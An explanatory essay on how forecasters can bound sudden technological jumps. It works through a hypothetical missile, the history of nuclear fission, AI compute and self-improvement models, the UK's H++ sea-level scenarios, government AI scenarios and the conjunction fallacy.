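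An analyst who has worked through the possible warning signs would write, "We would probably have seen a test of a foreign engine in the past two years, and we saw none, but we could not have seen work on a lighter casing." This is more useful than "there is no evidence of a longer-range missile".

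## Estimate how large and how fast a jump could be

Satellites could not have spotted work on a lighter casing, so people at the port at 800 kilometres still need to know how far a missile with that casing might fly, and how soon. No such missile has flown, so the test record doesn't include this information. An engineer can estimate the range from the weight of the casing and the energy in the fuel, and the timing from how long it takes to build and test a new design.

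The method works for other technologies too. The forecaster lists the ways in which the metric could leave its trend and, for each one, finds the limit of physics, supply or time that would stop it first. Converting each limit into years of ordinary progress then allows planners to compare them. If a metric normally grows by a factor of $g$ a year, and some event could multiply it by at most $F$ within $T$ years, the largest possible jump is

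$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g} - T$$

For a metric that grows by a fixed amount, such as missile range, AI Impacts' formula still applies. If the casing increased the range from 600 to 850 kilometres in two years, that would be a 123-year jump.

### A new physical principle: nuclear energy

By 1933, physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. Radium releases about three million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but over thousands of years. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, feared that people might release its energy before they had learned to live in peace. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, said that harnessing this energy could destroy the world, but that Rutherford doubted anyone could do it.

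A forecaster could estimate the ceiling from Einstein's equation $E = mc^2$ and published atomic masses. A uranium nucleus weighs roughly 0.09% more than the medium-sized nuclei that its parts could form. Splitting it would turn the difference into energy:

$$0.0009 \times (3 \times 10^8)^2 \approx 8 \times 10^{13} \text{ joules per kilogram}$$

TNT releases about 4.2 million joules per kilogram, so the ratio is about twenty million. The masses available in 1933 were less accurate, but good enough to estimate the order of magnitude. HackerNoon's *Nuclear Fission* equates one gram of uranium with three tons of coal. Burning coal releases about seven times as much energy per kilogram as exploding TNT, so this comparison also gives a ratio of about twenty million.

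In 1933, nobody knew how to extract the energy in atoms. On 11 September, Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Reports differ on how broad his claim was. In Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limits it to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. In a biography quoted in the notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), he adds that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy for commercial use. The limited claim was correct. Physicists were then bombarding atoms with accelerated protons, most of which missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. But the failure of this method was little evidence that others would fail, so it didn't support the broader claim.

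After reading about the speech, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep the reaction going by itself. If no neutrons were lost, about 81 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that described this chain reaction and the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain it. The application named uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up. But Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He also wanted to test all 92 elements, at a cost of about £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. In 1938 Szilard ruled out indium as well, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to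 withdraw the patent. Sixteen days later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiments that revealed the fission of uranium.

Szilard saw that the fragments of a split nucleus should give off neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who had reached the same idea independently, told him a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while he thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. He gave this account some twenty years later, so the wording may not be exact.

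Experiments soon settled their argument. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn used a rented gram of radium to look for the neutrons and saw them within an afternoon. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy, reports that Szilard's experiment, Fermi's and a French one all found about two neutrons released for each one absorbed.

The table shows what a careful forecaster could have said in late 1933, after hearing Szilard's idea.

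| Question | Answer in 1933 |
|---|---|
| How much energy could a kilogram release by splitting? | About twenty million times as much as TNT |
| What would a chain reaction need? | An element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs |
| Which element would work? | Unknown, and perhaps none |
| How much of it would a bomb need? | Unknown until somebody measured the neutrons |
| How soon could it happen? | Only after a search, then years of building |
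| How likely was it? | No defensible figure |

The forecaster could therefore have bounded the size of the jump, but had no good way to bound the cost or give a latest date. Even so, a government that knew the first row might have thought it reasonable to spend £2,000 on working on the third row.

To convert the ceiling into years, the forecaster needs to know how fast explosives had been improving. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Per kilogram, it was about 3,400 times as powerful as TNT, a gain of 11.7 doublings. AI Impacts counts the jump as about seven thousand years of progress, or about 600 years per doubling. At that pace, a twenty-million-fold gain equals about 14,500 years. The ceiling was almost 6,000 times what the first bomb achieved, but only about twice as high in years, because the conversion counts doublings.

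### A threshold where small gains change the outcome

Even with two neutrons per split, a chain reaction can die out, because some neutrons escape and others end up in atoms that don't split. Let $k$ be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. As long as $k$ is below 1, a single neutron leads to a limited total:

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

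If $k$ is 0.90, the total is 10 neutrons, and if $k$ is 0.99, it is 100. If $k$ is 1, the reaction keeps itself going, and above 1 it grows until something changes the conditions or the fuel runs down.

In 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson were inclined to think that uranium in water would pass this threshold. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting. Szilard switched to graphite, which looked very promising in his calculations that July.

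Forecasting a threshold requires estimating how far away it is and what happens beyond it. If $k$ is 0.90 and engineers raise it by 0.02 a year, it will reach 1 in five years without ever jumping, but energy output will then rise from almost nothing towards the limit set by the fuel. Tracking $k$ gives five years of warning, whereas tracking energy output gives almost none. A single lucky improvement of 0.04 in $k$, equal to only two years of progress, would bring the whole rise in output two years closer.

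### Stockpiles that lack one part

Sometimes most of a technology already exists but is useless without one missing part. *Discontinuous paths*, a short post about routes to very capable AI, describes a hypothetical case in which an advanced civilisation has locked up its nanotechnology nearby. Our lock-picking tools improve gradually for years without giving us any nanotechnology, until one of them opens the door. The post gives brain emulation (copying a human brain into a computer) as a real case of this kind, since we would in effect be stealing a working design instead of inventing one.

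To estimate the size of the jump, the forecaster asks what the other parts could do if the missing one arrived tomorrow. Suppose the neighbour's engines could already carry a missile 780 kilometres, but its guidance fails beyond 600. Better guidance would add 180 kilometres at once, equal to 90 years of progress at 2 kilometres a year. Until the guidance improves, each improvement to the engines makes the eventual jump larger.

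In AI, the obvious stockpile is computing power. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* estimates that American AI data centres have a capacity of about 5 gigawatts, and that AI's power demand divides about equally between training models, running experiments and serving users. If a new method let developers put all of this capacity into training, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used) would triple. Training compute recently grew fourfold a year, so tripling it would add about 0.8 years of growth ($\ln 3 / \ln 4$). This stockpile is too small to produce a large jump by itself.

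### A surge of money

A government or company may also decide to spend far more than before. More money has little effect once the buyer has bought everything for sale, so supply sets the upper bound on the jump.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines four limits on the largest training run: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency, the delay that builds up as chips exchange signals. It concludes that a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. Power is likely to run short first, then chips. Latency would limit a run on today's designs to somewhere between $3 \times 10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ operations.

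These figures leave little room for a jump, because the ceiling for 2030 is close to the ordinary trend. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the 2030 run would be ten thousand times larger. According to the study's introduction, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a ten-thousand-fold increase takes 6.6 years. A developer who somehow got round the shortages of power and chips could do a run 15 to 500 times larger still before latency became the limit, equal to another 2 to 4.5 years of growth at the same rate.

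A sudden purchase runs into the supply of chips even sooner. A developer who already buys a fifth of the world's new AI chips can buy at most five times as many, whatever the budget. Five times as much compute as the trend predicts for that date is worth $\ln 5 / \ln 4$, or 1.2 years. (There are no elapsed years to subtract, because the comparison is with the trend on the same date.)

The trend may not last. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, its share of that supply grows 1.6-fold a year. A run that began with 5% of the supply would need all of it in a little over six years. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that natural text for training will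 run out at around the same time. Progress that would take about six years at the earlier pace would then take 20 to 25 years.

The same purchase of compute counts as a larger jump when the trend is slower. If growth in compute fell from fourfold to about 1.5-fold a year, a fivefold increase would equal four years of progress instead of 1.2. The forecaster should therefore state the baseline rate next to the result. Otherwise a planner might think the technology had become more prone to large jumps when only its ordinary progress had slowed.

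### Feedback: technology that speeds up its own development

AI may also jump by helping with AI research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists substantial automation of research and development among the most credible reasons for progress to depart from its trend, alongside supply bottlenecks and changes in investment or regulation. In the purest version, AI systems improve their own software on existing computers, without anyone buying more chips.

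Whether such a loop accelerates depends on $E$, the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when the technology becomes 1% better. Without any extra researchers or computers, growth speeds up if $E$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For example, if software becomes 10% better and its yearly improvement rises by 15%, the growth rate goes up, because 1.15/1.10 is more than 1. If the yearly improvement rises by only 5%, the growth rate falls.

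Two forces determine $E$. Better AI does more research, which raises it, but the easy discoveries come first, which lowers it. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, emphasises the second. Computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to put in far more labour and money. Thorstad also recalls a well-known model from 1960 that extrapolated accelerating population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

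Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the self-improvement loop is now. They calculate that each extra point on an index of AI capability must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came out, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the figure seems to be rising, so it doesn't set an upper limit for next year.

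*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is less reassuring. In its model, AI must do a growing share of research tasks while using less and less computing power to do them. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The loop accelerated in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on efficiency would therefore help a forecaster more than further debate about the 49% figure.

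The same model gives a ceiling on research at any given moment. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, even unlimited amounts of AI labour can raise research capacity to at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what humans would achieve alone, where $\sigma$ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. The last few tasks matter most, because humans become the bottleneck.

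#### How many years could it compress into one?

An accelerating loop may still produce little progress before it stops. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much it would produce in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI has taken over all AI research, then run simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, how quickly returns diminish, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They give about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

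A simple example shows why the software limit matters. Suppose automation doubles the pace of progress, and every further year's worth of progress doubles it again. The first year's worth then takes six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks. Four years of progress take just over eleven months, and ten years take less than twelve. In theory any amount of progress would fit within twelve months, so only the limit on software determines whether the jump is four years' worth of progress or forty.

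That limit is the weakest of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden based it on asking people how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain. In the online discussion of the paper, one author accepts that the uncertainty is "way bigger" than the simulation allows, which would make very large jumps more likely. The 20% estimate is therefore a better reason to study a ten-year jump than to believe that its probability is close to 20%.

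#### The objection from computing power

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If the number of researchers rises sharply but computing power doesn't, they may have to wait to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how serious this problem is. It uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative price of the two changed.

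One study measured the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when they are useful only in fixed proportions. The estimate was 2.58 when the study counted raw computing power, which suggests that researchers could make up for a lack of computers. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the study instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

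If labour and computing power have equal weight and the elasticity takes an intermediate value of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would at most double research output. Software could then make at most about two years of progress in one year, however good the researchers were. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no such limit.

The data don't show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing. They assumed that research computing was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, and they warn that this could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues also list experiments as a possible bottleneck, while Tadepalli leaves computing for training and experiments out of the model. Nobody has yet shown whether a ten-year compression is possible, so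 a bound should include it and mark it as unverified.

### A jump from a different kind of AI

All of these estimates start from today's language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could learn the way the brain does, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models probably won't lead to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. He expects it to come instead from a method that nobody has invented yet, based on principles similar to those of the human brain and needing fairly little computing power. He guesses that once this method does anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away.

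The argument doesn't depend on any sign that language models are accelerating. Their progress would look just as steady whether or not somebody was about to discover the other method, just as nobody could learn about the lighter casing from tests of ordinary missiles. Byrnes's main evidence is that the brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts.

A forecaster can convert the research estimate into calendar time. If the work divides perfectly, 60 people could do 30 person-years of research in six months, and ten people would need three years. The size of the jump is harder to estimate. If Byrnes is right that language models would never reach superintelligence, the forecaster can't measure the jump in years of progress on their trend, and should instead state the level of ability and the earliest date it could arrive.

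One reply is that the brain shows the goal is achievable, but not that research will reach it quickly. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years. New AI methods have also usually needed long engineering work after their first promising results. By Byrnes's own comparison, closing the same gap takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*, so the two estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and there is no measurement to settle which is closer. Language models will also keep improving, and if they are already very capable when the new method arrives, the jump will be smaller.

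Google DeepMind's point that large research efforts tend to progress smoothly is a weaker reply, because the company makes an exception for paradigm changes. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is a good reason to doubt anyone who calls such a jump likely, but it doesn't justify leaving the jump out of a bound, because a bound is not an estimate of likelihood. Planning a whole budget around Byrnes's guess would be unreasonable, but if a bound covers only language models, its title should include that limit.

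### Combine the estimates with care

Some of these jumps can happen together. If a developer buys five times as many chips and also triples the share used for training, training compute rises fifteenfold, equal to about two years of progress (1.2 plus 0.8). But the developer can't also get the full gain from software feedback, because the AI researchers need the computers now being used for training. The same problem would arise if the lighter casing could not withstand the foreign engine. The forecaster should add only the jumps that could share the same money, machines and materials, and otherwise take the largest.

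A ceiling can also be correct but too high to be useful. Turning a kilogram of matter entirely into energy would release about 21 billion times as much as a kilogram of TNT, a thousand times more than fission. That number would not have helped a planner in 1939. Limits on how much of a bomb could be fuel and how much of the fuel could react are more useful. In the Hiroshima bomb, uranium made up about 1.5% of the weight, and only about 1.2% of the uranium split. Multiplying the fission figure of twenty million by both percentages gives about 3,600 times the energy of TNT per kilogram of bomb, close to the actual value. Nobody knew these percentages in 1939, but an engineer who guessed 10% for each would have lowered the ceiling a hundredfold and still kept it above the bomb's actual strength.

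Forecasters most often forget the time it takes to build and test. Szilard and Zinn detected the neutrons released by fission in an afternoon, but the first nuclear explosion came in July 1945, six and a half years after the news of fission, despite an enormous budget. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish among feedback through AI software, through better chips, and through more chips. Software can change within days, while a chip factory takes years to build.

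Training time limits even software progress. In the example where each year's worth of progress takes half as long as the last, suppose every step needs at least three months of training and testing. The first step takes six months, and the second and third take three months each. That allows three years' worth of progress in one year, whereas without the minimum there was no limit. For the missile, the two years between a first test and deployment also limit how soon a jump could arrive. If nobody has launched the lighter casing yet, the port at 800 kilometres has at least two years to prepare, even if its engineers can't say whether the casing will ever work.

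## Write the radical case so that it is not read as a forecast

Suppose the port's engineers write that within ten years a missile with a lighter casing could fly 850 kilometres. A newspaper then reports that the neighbour is building an 850-kilometre missile, and the port's insurers raise their premiums. The engineers meant only that nothing they know rules out such a missile. Other people will shorten and copy the sentence, so the engineers need a wording that keeps its meaning when shortened.

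British coastal planners have used a statement of this kind, called H++ ("high-plus-plus"), since 2009. It gives a range for how far the sea around the UK could rise by 2100 if the polar ice sheets shrank much faster than climate models projected.

### Why London's planners needed H++

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected London from storm surges since 1984. Its designers expected the flood defences to last until about 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began the Thames Estuary 2100 project to plan what should follow. About 1.25 million people live on the flood plain, and upgrading or replacing the barrier would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion. A new barrier takes many years to plan and build, so the planners could not wait to see how far the sea would rise.

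Climate models could not give the planners a height of sea-level rise to prepare for. In 2007 the IPCC acknowledged that its models left out changes in the flow of the ice sheets, so its projections were probably too low. A group of scientists and practitioners led by van de Wal notes that cautious planners often ask about the extremes of sea-level rise, which existing models define poorly.

### How scientists derived the range

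Slides by Wade, Gouldby and colleagues (2014) give ordinary projections of 20 to 83 centimetres of sea level rise for London by 2100, and an H++ range of 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres.

Jason Lowe and colleagues published H++ in 2009 as part of the UK's national climate projections, UKCP09. They took the bottom of the range from the highest sea-level rise in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. They based the top on evidence from outside the climate models. This included how fast the sea rose in the last interglacial, a warm period about 125,000 years ago when the climate was in some ways like today's, and estimates of how fast glaciers can flow.

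In a 2008 paper, the glaciologists Pfeffer, Harper and O'Neel used limits on how fast ice can flow to set a limit on sea-level rise. Much of the ice lost from ice sheets reaches the sea through outlets of known size, so they could calculate how fast that ice would have to move to produce a given rise. They concluded that the sea could rise by about 2 metres by 2100 only if every process quickly sped up to an extreme limit, and that anything higher was physically untenable. Under conditions they considered more plausible, the rise was about 0.8 metres. Engineers set the missile's limit of 900 kilometres in the same way.

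### Why H++ has no probability

UKCP09 gave no probabilities even for ordinary sea-level rise. The Hadley Centre's *UKCP09* (2017), the official record of the data, reports that the ordinary projections show the spread of results from eleven climate models, which the scientists treated as equally plausible. The share of models projecting more than 1.9 metres would not have given the probability of such a rise, because the models left out the ice movements that could cause it.

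H++ also depends partly on expert judgement. The Hadley Centre, the climate research centre of the UK's Met Office, wanted it to make users think about "thresholds of existing systems and the limits to adaptation". A planner can do this without giving the scenario a probability, for example by finding the water level at which a pumping station would flood.

The Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, describes H++ scenarios as highly unlikely in *Why it's sensible to stress test climate change adaptation plans*, but says that nobody can state exactly how improbable each one is. That description should stop readers from treating 1.9 metres as the expected rise. But one planner may take "highly unlikely" to mean one in ten and another one in a thousand, so the forecaster should add that the phrase does not come from a calculation.

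### How the Thames plan used the range

The Thames team first worked out the water level at which each part of the defences would stop giving enough protection, and the level beyond which London would be very hard to protect in its present form. It then compared these levels with the sea-level projections.

Suppose one wall can withstand a rise of 70 centimetres, another 1.2 metres and a third 2.5 metres. The 70-centimetre wall could fail within the ordinary range, so it needs attention in any case. The 1.2-metre wall could fail only within H++, so engineers should check whether they could raise it later. The 2.5-metre wall would hold even under H++, so H++ is no reason to spend more on it.

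According to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, the Thames planners considered four packages of measures, ranging from improving the existing defences to building a barrage across the estuary. H++ helped engineers check whether a smaller package would leave room for a larger one. The Climate Change Committee points out that a plan doesn't have to protect fully against H++, because that depends on the extra cost and on how much risk people will accept. The planners designed the most expensive measures in detail but postponed them until sea level or another indicator crossed an agreed threshold.

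The range also changed during the project. The team first assumed that extreme water levels, which include storm surges, could rise by up to 4.2 metres in the worst case, and lowered that figure to 2.7 metres after the research for UKCP09. Planners who had treated the first figure as a forecast might have started building for a 4.2-metre rise.

Scientists later extended H++ to heatwaves, cold snaps, heavy and low rainfall, droughts, floods and windstorms. The Met Office's *Developing H++ climate change scenarios* describes these cases as typically at the edge of, or outside, the 10th to 90th percentile range of the UKCP09 projections. This is a looser standard than a limit on the speed of ice, because a fifth of outcomes should fall outside that range if the projections are right. A planner who sees "H++" in both a sea wall plan and a heatwave plan could wrongly assume that the two cases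 are equally extreme.

### What changed after users complained

By 2025, H++ had become part of official planning guidance in England, and engineers used it to test nuclear sites and other major projects. *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* (Weeks, Allison and colleagues, 2025) revised it because it was out of date on ice-sheet instability and consultations with its users had revealed limitations. The researchers came from the Met Office and the Environment Agency, so people who had to apply the guidance helped to write it.

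Users wanted figures for particular places, continuous projections to 2300, and information on how fast the sea could rise. The new high-end case therefore gives sea level year by year. In this case, the rise at every UK capital city exceeds 1 metre by 2100, 4 metres by 2150, 9 metres by 2200 and 15 metres by 2300, with a peak rate of more than 100 millimetres a year. An engineer who looked only at 2100 would miss nearly all of this rise, which matters for a nuclear site that will still need protection in 2150.

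The revision also changed how planners use the high-end case. An earlier summary, *A new framework to explore high-end sea-level rise for the UK* (Weeks, Allison and colleagues, 2025), described two steps. Planners first check a decision against the single high-end case. If the decision would change, they compare their options, and the damage each would leave, across a wider set of plausible cases. A car park that the council will replace in twenty years needs only the first step, while a power station probably needs both.

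The published version adds a decision game. *A new way for coastal planners to explore the costs* (Sidik) describes a workshop for consultants, coastal managers and climate advisers. The researchers presented an imaginary coastal city and revealed its sea level step by step, so participants had to live with their earlier decisions. The researchers, who were assessing their own workshop, report that participants came to understand the long-term consequences well. The format has an obvious advantage over a table of sea levels for 2100, because players do not know at the start that they are in the extreme case, just as real planners would not.

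The summary from March 2025 called the high-end case a "screening scenario", and the paper published in November called it a "screening storyline". Palmer, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for physically consistent storylines of UK future mean sea level*, define a storyline as a physically consistent account of how events could unfold. It must be physically possible but needs no prior estimate of likelihood. Palmer and colleagues give five storylines for the UK, including moderate ones, so a reader can compare the high-end case with a path that fits current emissions pledges.

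They also criticise surveys that ask experts for a number, because nobody can reproduce the result and readers usually can't find the physical reasoning behind it. They contrast these surveys with van de Wal's method, in which experts first identify plausible chains of processes and then judge each link. Showing the links lets critics identify any they doubt.

### Storylines for other kinds of climate shock

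British planners had few extreme climate scenarios they could use in risk assessments, except for sea level. *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* (Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents six long-term storylines to fill this gap.

| Storyline | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Stronger global warming | The world warms by well over 4°C |
| Rapid cuts in aerosols, fine particles that cool the climate | Up to 0.75°C of extra UK warming, with a peak in 2040 |
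| A volcanic eruption like Tambora's in 1815 | Up to 2.5°C of UK cooling, which fades within five years |
| Stronger Arctic warming | UK winters 1.5°C colder by 2100 than they would otherwise be |
| Collapse of Atlantic currents | Up to 2.5°C or 6°C of UK cooling, depending on the current |
| Faster loss of polar ice | 2.0 to 2.2 metres of UK sea-level rise by 2100 |

Five of the six storylines make the UK warmer or colder than expected for largely unrelated reasons, so a single "worst case" would have hidden most of them. For example, a farmer who prepared only for extreme heat would not be ready for the collapse of an Atlantic current. A second set of storylines covers extreme months and seasons that could occur in any year, such as a month with three times the usual rain.

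Arnell and colleagues call their storylines physically plausible but assign them no likelihoods, because both the causes and their probabilities are too uncertain. They present most of the storylines as changes to add to an ordinary projection. To use the volcanic eruption storyline, a planner has to start with the expected temperature for that year and subtract up to 2.5°C, and so still sees the ordinary forecast.

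The storylines describe what could happen to the climate and leave users to work out the damage. A road engineer and a hospital manager can both use the same cold-winter storyline without accepting someone else's account of which roads close. This keeps the storylines short and separates disputes about the climate from disputes about the damage.

The sea-level storyline shows that setting even a physical limit requires a lot of judgement. The Met Office's *Climate change and sea level rise* (2024) gives the IPCC's likely global rise by 2100 as 0.55 to 0.90 metres under high emissions. Arnell and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the IPCC's high-end storyline to reach 2.0 to 2.2 metres. Palmer and colleagues obtained slightly lower figures from the same assessment because they chose a different percentile. A user should know which percentile produced the number, because the sea could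 rise by more than 2.2 metres.

### What carries over to technology

A technology forecaster can copy much of this approach. The Thames team began with the levels at which its defences would fail, and a city can likewise begin with the 650 kilometres that a missile would have to fly to reach it. The forecaster can present the expected path next to the extreme one and show the chain of events that connects them. It also helps to consult users, who may need to know how fast a metric could change more than how far.

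The limits themselves transfer less well to technology. Ice has a known volume and leaves through known outlets, so glaciologists can work out how fast it would have to move. Nobody can list all the ways to build a better missile. A new fuel could break the 900-kilometre limit, just as the 1987 ceramic exceeded the theoretical limit for superconductors.

The past is also less helpful for bounding technological jumps. Scientists could see from the last interglacial roughly what ice sheets had done in a warm climate, but an unprecedented technology has no earlier version to study. Technology can also change faster than ice. A missile's range can change in one test, while a tide gauge would record a rise of 100 millimetres a year long before the sea had risen by several metres. Publishing a bound does not affect the ice, but a rival engineer who reads that a range of 850 kilometres may be possible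 could start work on the casing.

Estimates of physical limits can be wrong even for ice. The top of the H++ sea-level range was 1.9 metres in 2009, and Sidik reports that planners were still using it in 2025, although recent evidence suggested that a larger rise was plausible. A bound on a technology should expire sooner than that and state clearly which designs it covers.

### How the UK government built its AI scenarios

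The Government Office for Science had no physical limit to start from when it wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, so it brought together more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain: AI capability, access to AI, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each factor became an axis with a plausible but extreme outcome for 2030 at each end.

Choosing one end of each of the five axes gives 32 combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that were implausible or inconsistent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a full narrative for each.

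Because the experts voted for variety, the number of scenarios of each kind does not show how probable that kind is. AI progress slows in two of the five 2026 scenarios. An official who gives each scenario an equal chance would conclude that a slowdown has a 40% probability, although nobody has estimated that probability. The office's reason for adding one new scenario, "Augmented Growth", was also unrelated to likelihood. It wanted to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

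For the June 2026 update, the office rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from AI adoption, bringing the number of axes to six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis and warned that 1 and 5 are not absolute limits. Even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. The office chose the ends of each axis to give contrast and did not derive them from what could stop progress, so even extreme ends are not bounds.

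In "Take-Off", which scores 5 for capability, automating AI research sets off rapid improvement, and the leading systems overtake human experts from 2029. The office left out likelihoods, as the OECD did for its own AI scenarios. It also left out any response by the UK government, so that departments could test their policies against an unaltered future.

The office calls its scenarios tools, not predictions, but alongside them it lists findings such as "AI capabilities will continue to increase", which is a forecast. The finding is probably right, but placing it next to the "Take-Off" scenario could make the whole document look like a prediction. The office could have avoided this by using separate headings for what it expects and what it only wants departments to test.

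### What a sound statement contains

Somebody who reads only one paragraph about a radical case should still be able to answer five questions.

- Which quantity could change, how far and by when?
- What does present evidence lead the forecaster to expect instead?
- What would have to be true for the extreme value to occur?
- Which observation would show that the limit is too high or too low?
- Which decisions is the statement for, and which is it not for?

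The following paragraph answers them for an invented battery with electrodes made of a thin salt film.

> By the end of 2036, batteries with salt-film electrodes could store up to 800 watt-hours per kilogram. The best batteries on sale now store 300 and gain about 10 a year, so the expected figure for 2036 is 400, with an ordinary range of 370 to 430. No test so far gives a reason to expect more. To reach 800, someone would have to make a film that survives 1,000 charges (the record is 40), and a manufacturer would then need at least four years to build a factory. The film can store at most 2,000 watt-hours per kilogram and can make up at most 40% of a safe battery's weight, which gives the limit of 800. If tests show that the film cracks when it stores more than 1,500 watt-hours per kilogram, the limit falls to 600. If someone builds a safe battery with a larger share of film, the limit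 is too low. The limit does not cover other new materials, and there are too few similar cases to estimate the probability of reaching it. Airports can use it to check whether they could add power lines later, but should not use it to predict demand for electric flights.

A rise from 300 to 800 in ten years would be a 40-year jump. A reader can dispute the 40% or the four years and work out how a different figure would change the limit.

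A bad version can use the same number:

> Salt-film batteries are about to transform flight. It is 2036, and a silent 40-seat plane leaves Leeds for Rotterdam every morning. The ferry company has closed, and airports that failed to prepare are selling their land. Batteries could reach 800 watt-hours per kilogram, and experts agree that nobody can rule this out.

The bad version leaves out the expected 400, so an airport manager will probably remember 800. "Nobody can rule this out" would fit 1,600 just as well. No test result could prove the paragraph wrong before 2036. The manager also can't tell whether the battery caused the ferry company to close, so doesn't know which part of the story to prepare for.

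By these standards, "Take-Off" states its intended use well and names a mechanism, the automation of AI research. It is weaker as a bound, because it gives no measured quantity and no observation that would count against it. The Government Office for Science tells departments to work out for themselves what they would need to monitor. A department would have to do that before using "Take-Off" for more than discussion.

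### Why vivid detail makes a case seem more likely

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less probable or leave its probability unchanged. A plane may fly from Leeds without the ferry company closing, but the plane cannot fly and the ferry company close without the plane flying. In symbols, for any events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which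 cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Some critics say the students may have understood "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, but a misreading of that kind doesn't explain this result, because neither group saw the other question.

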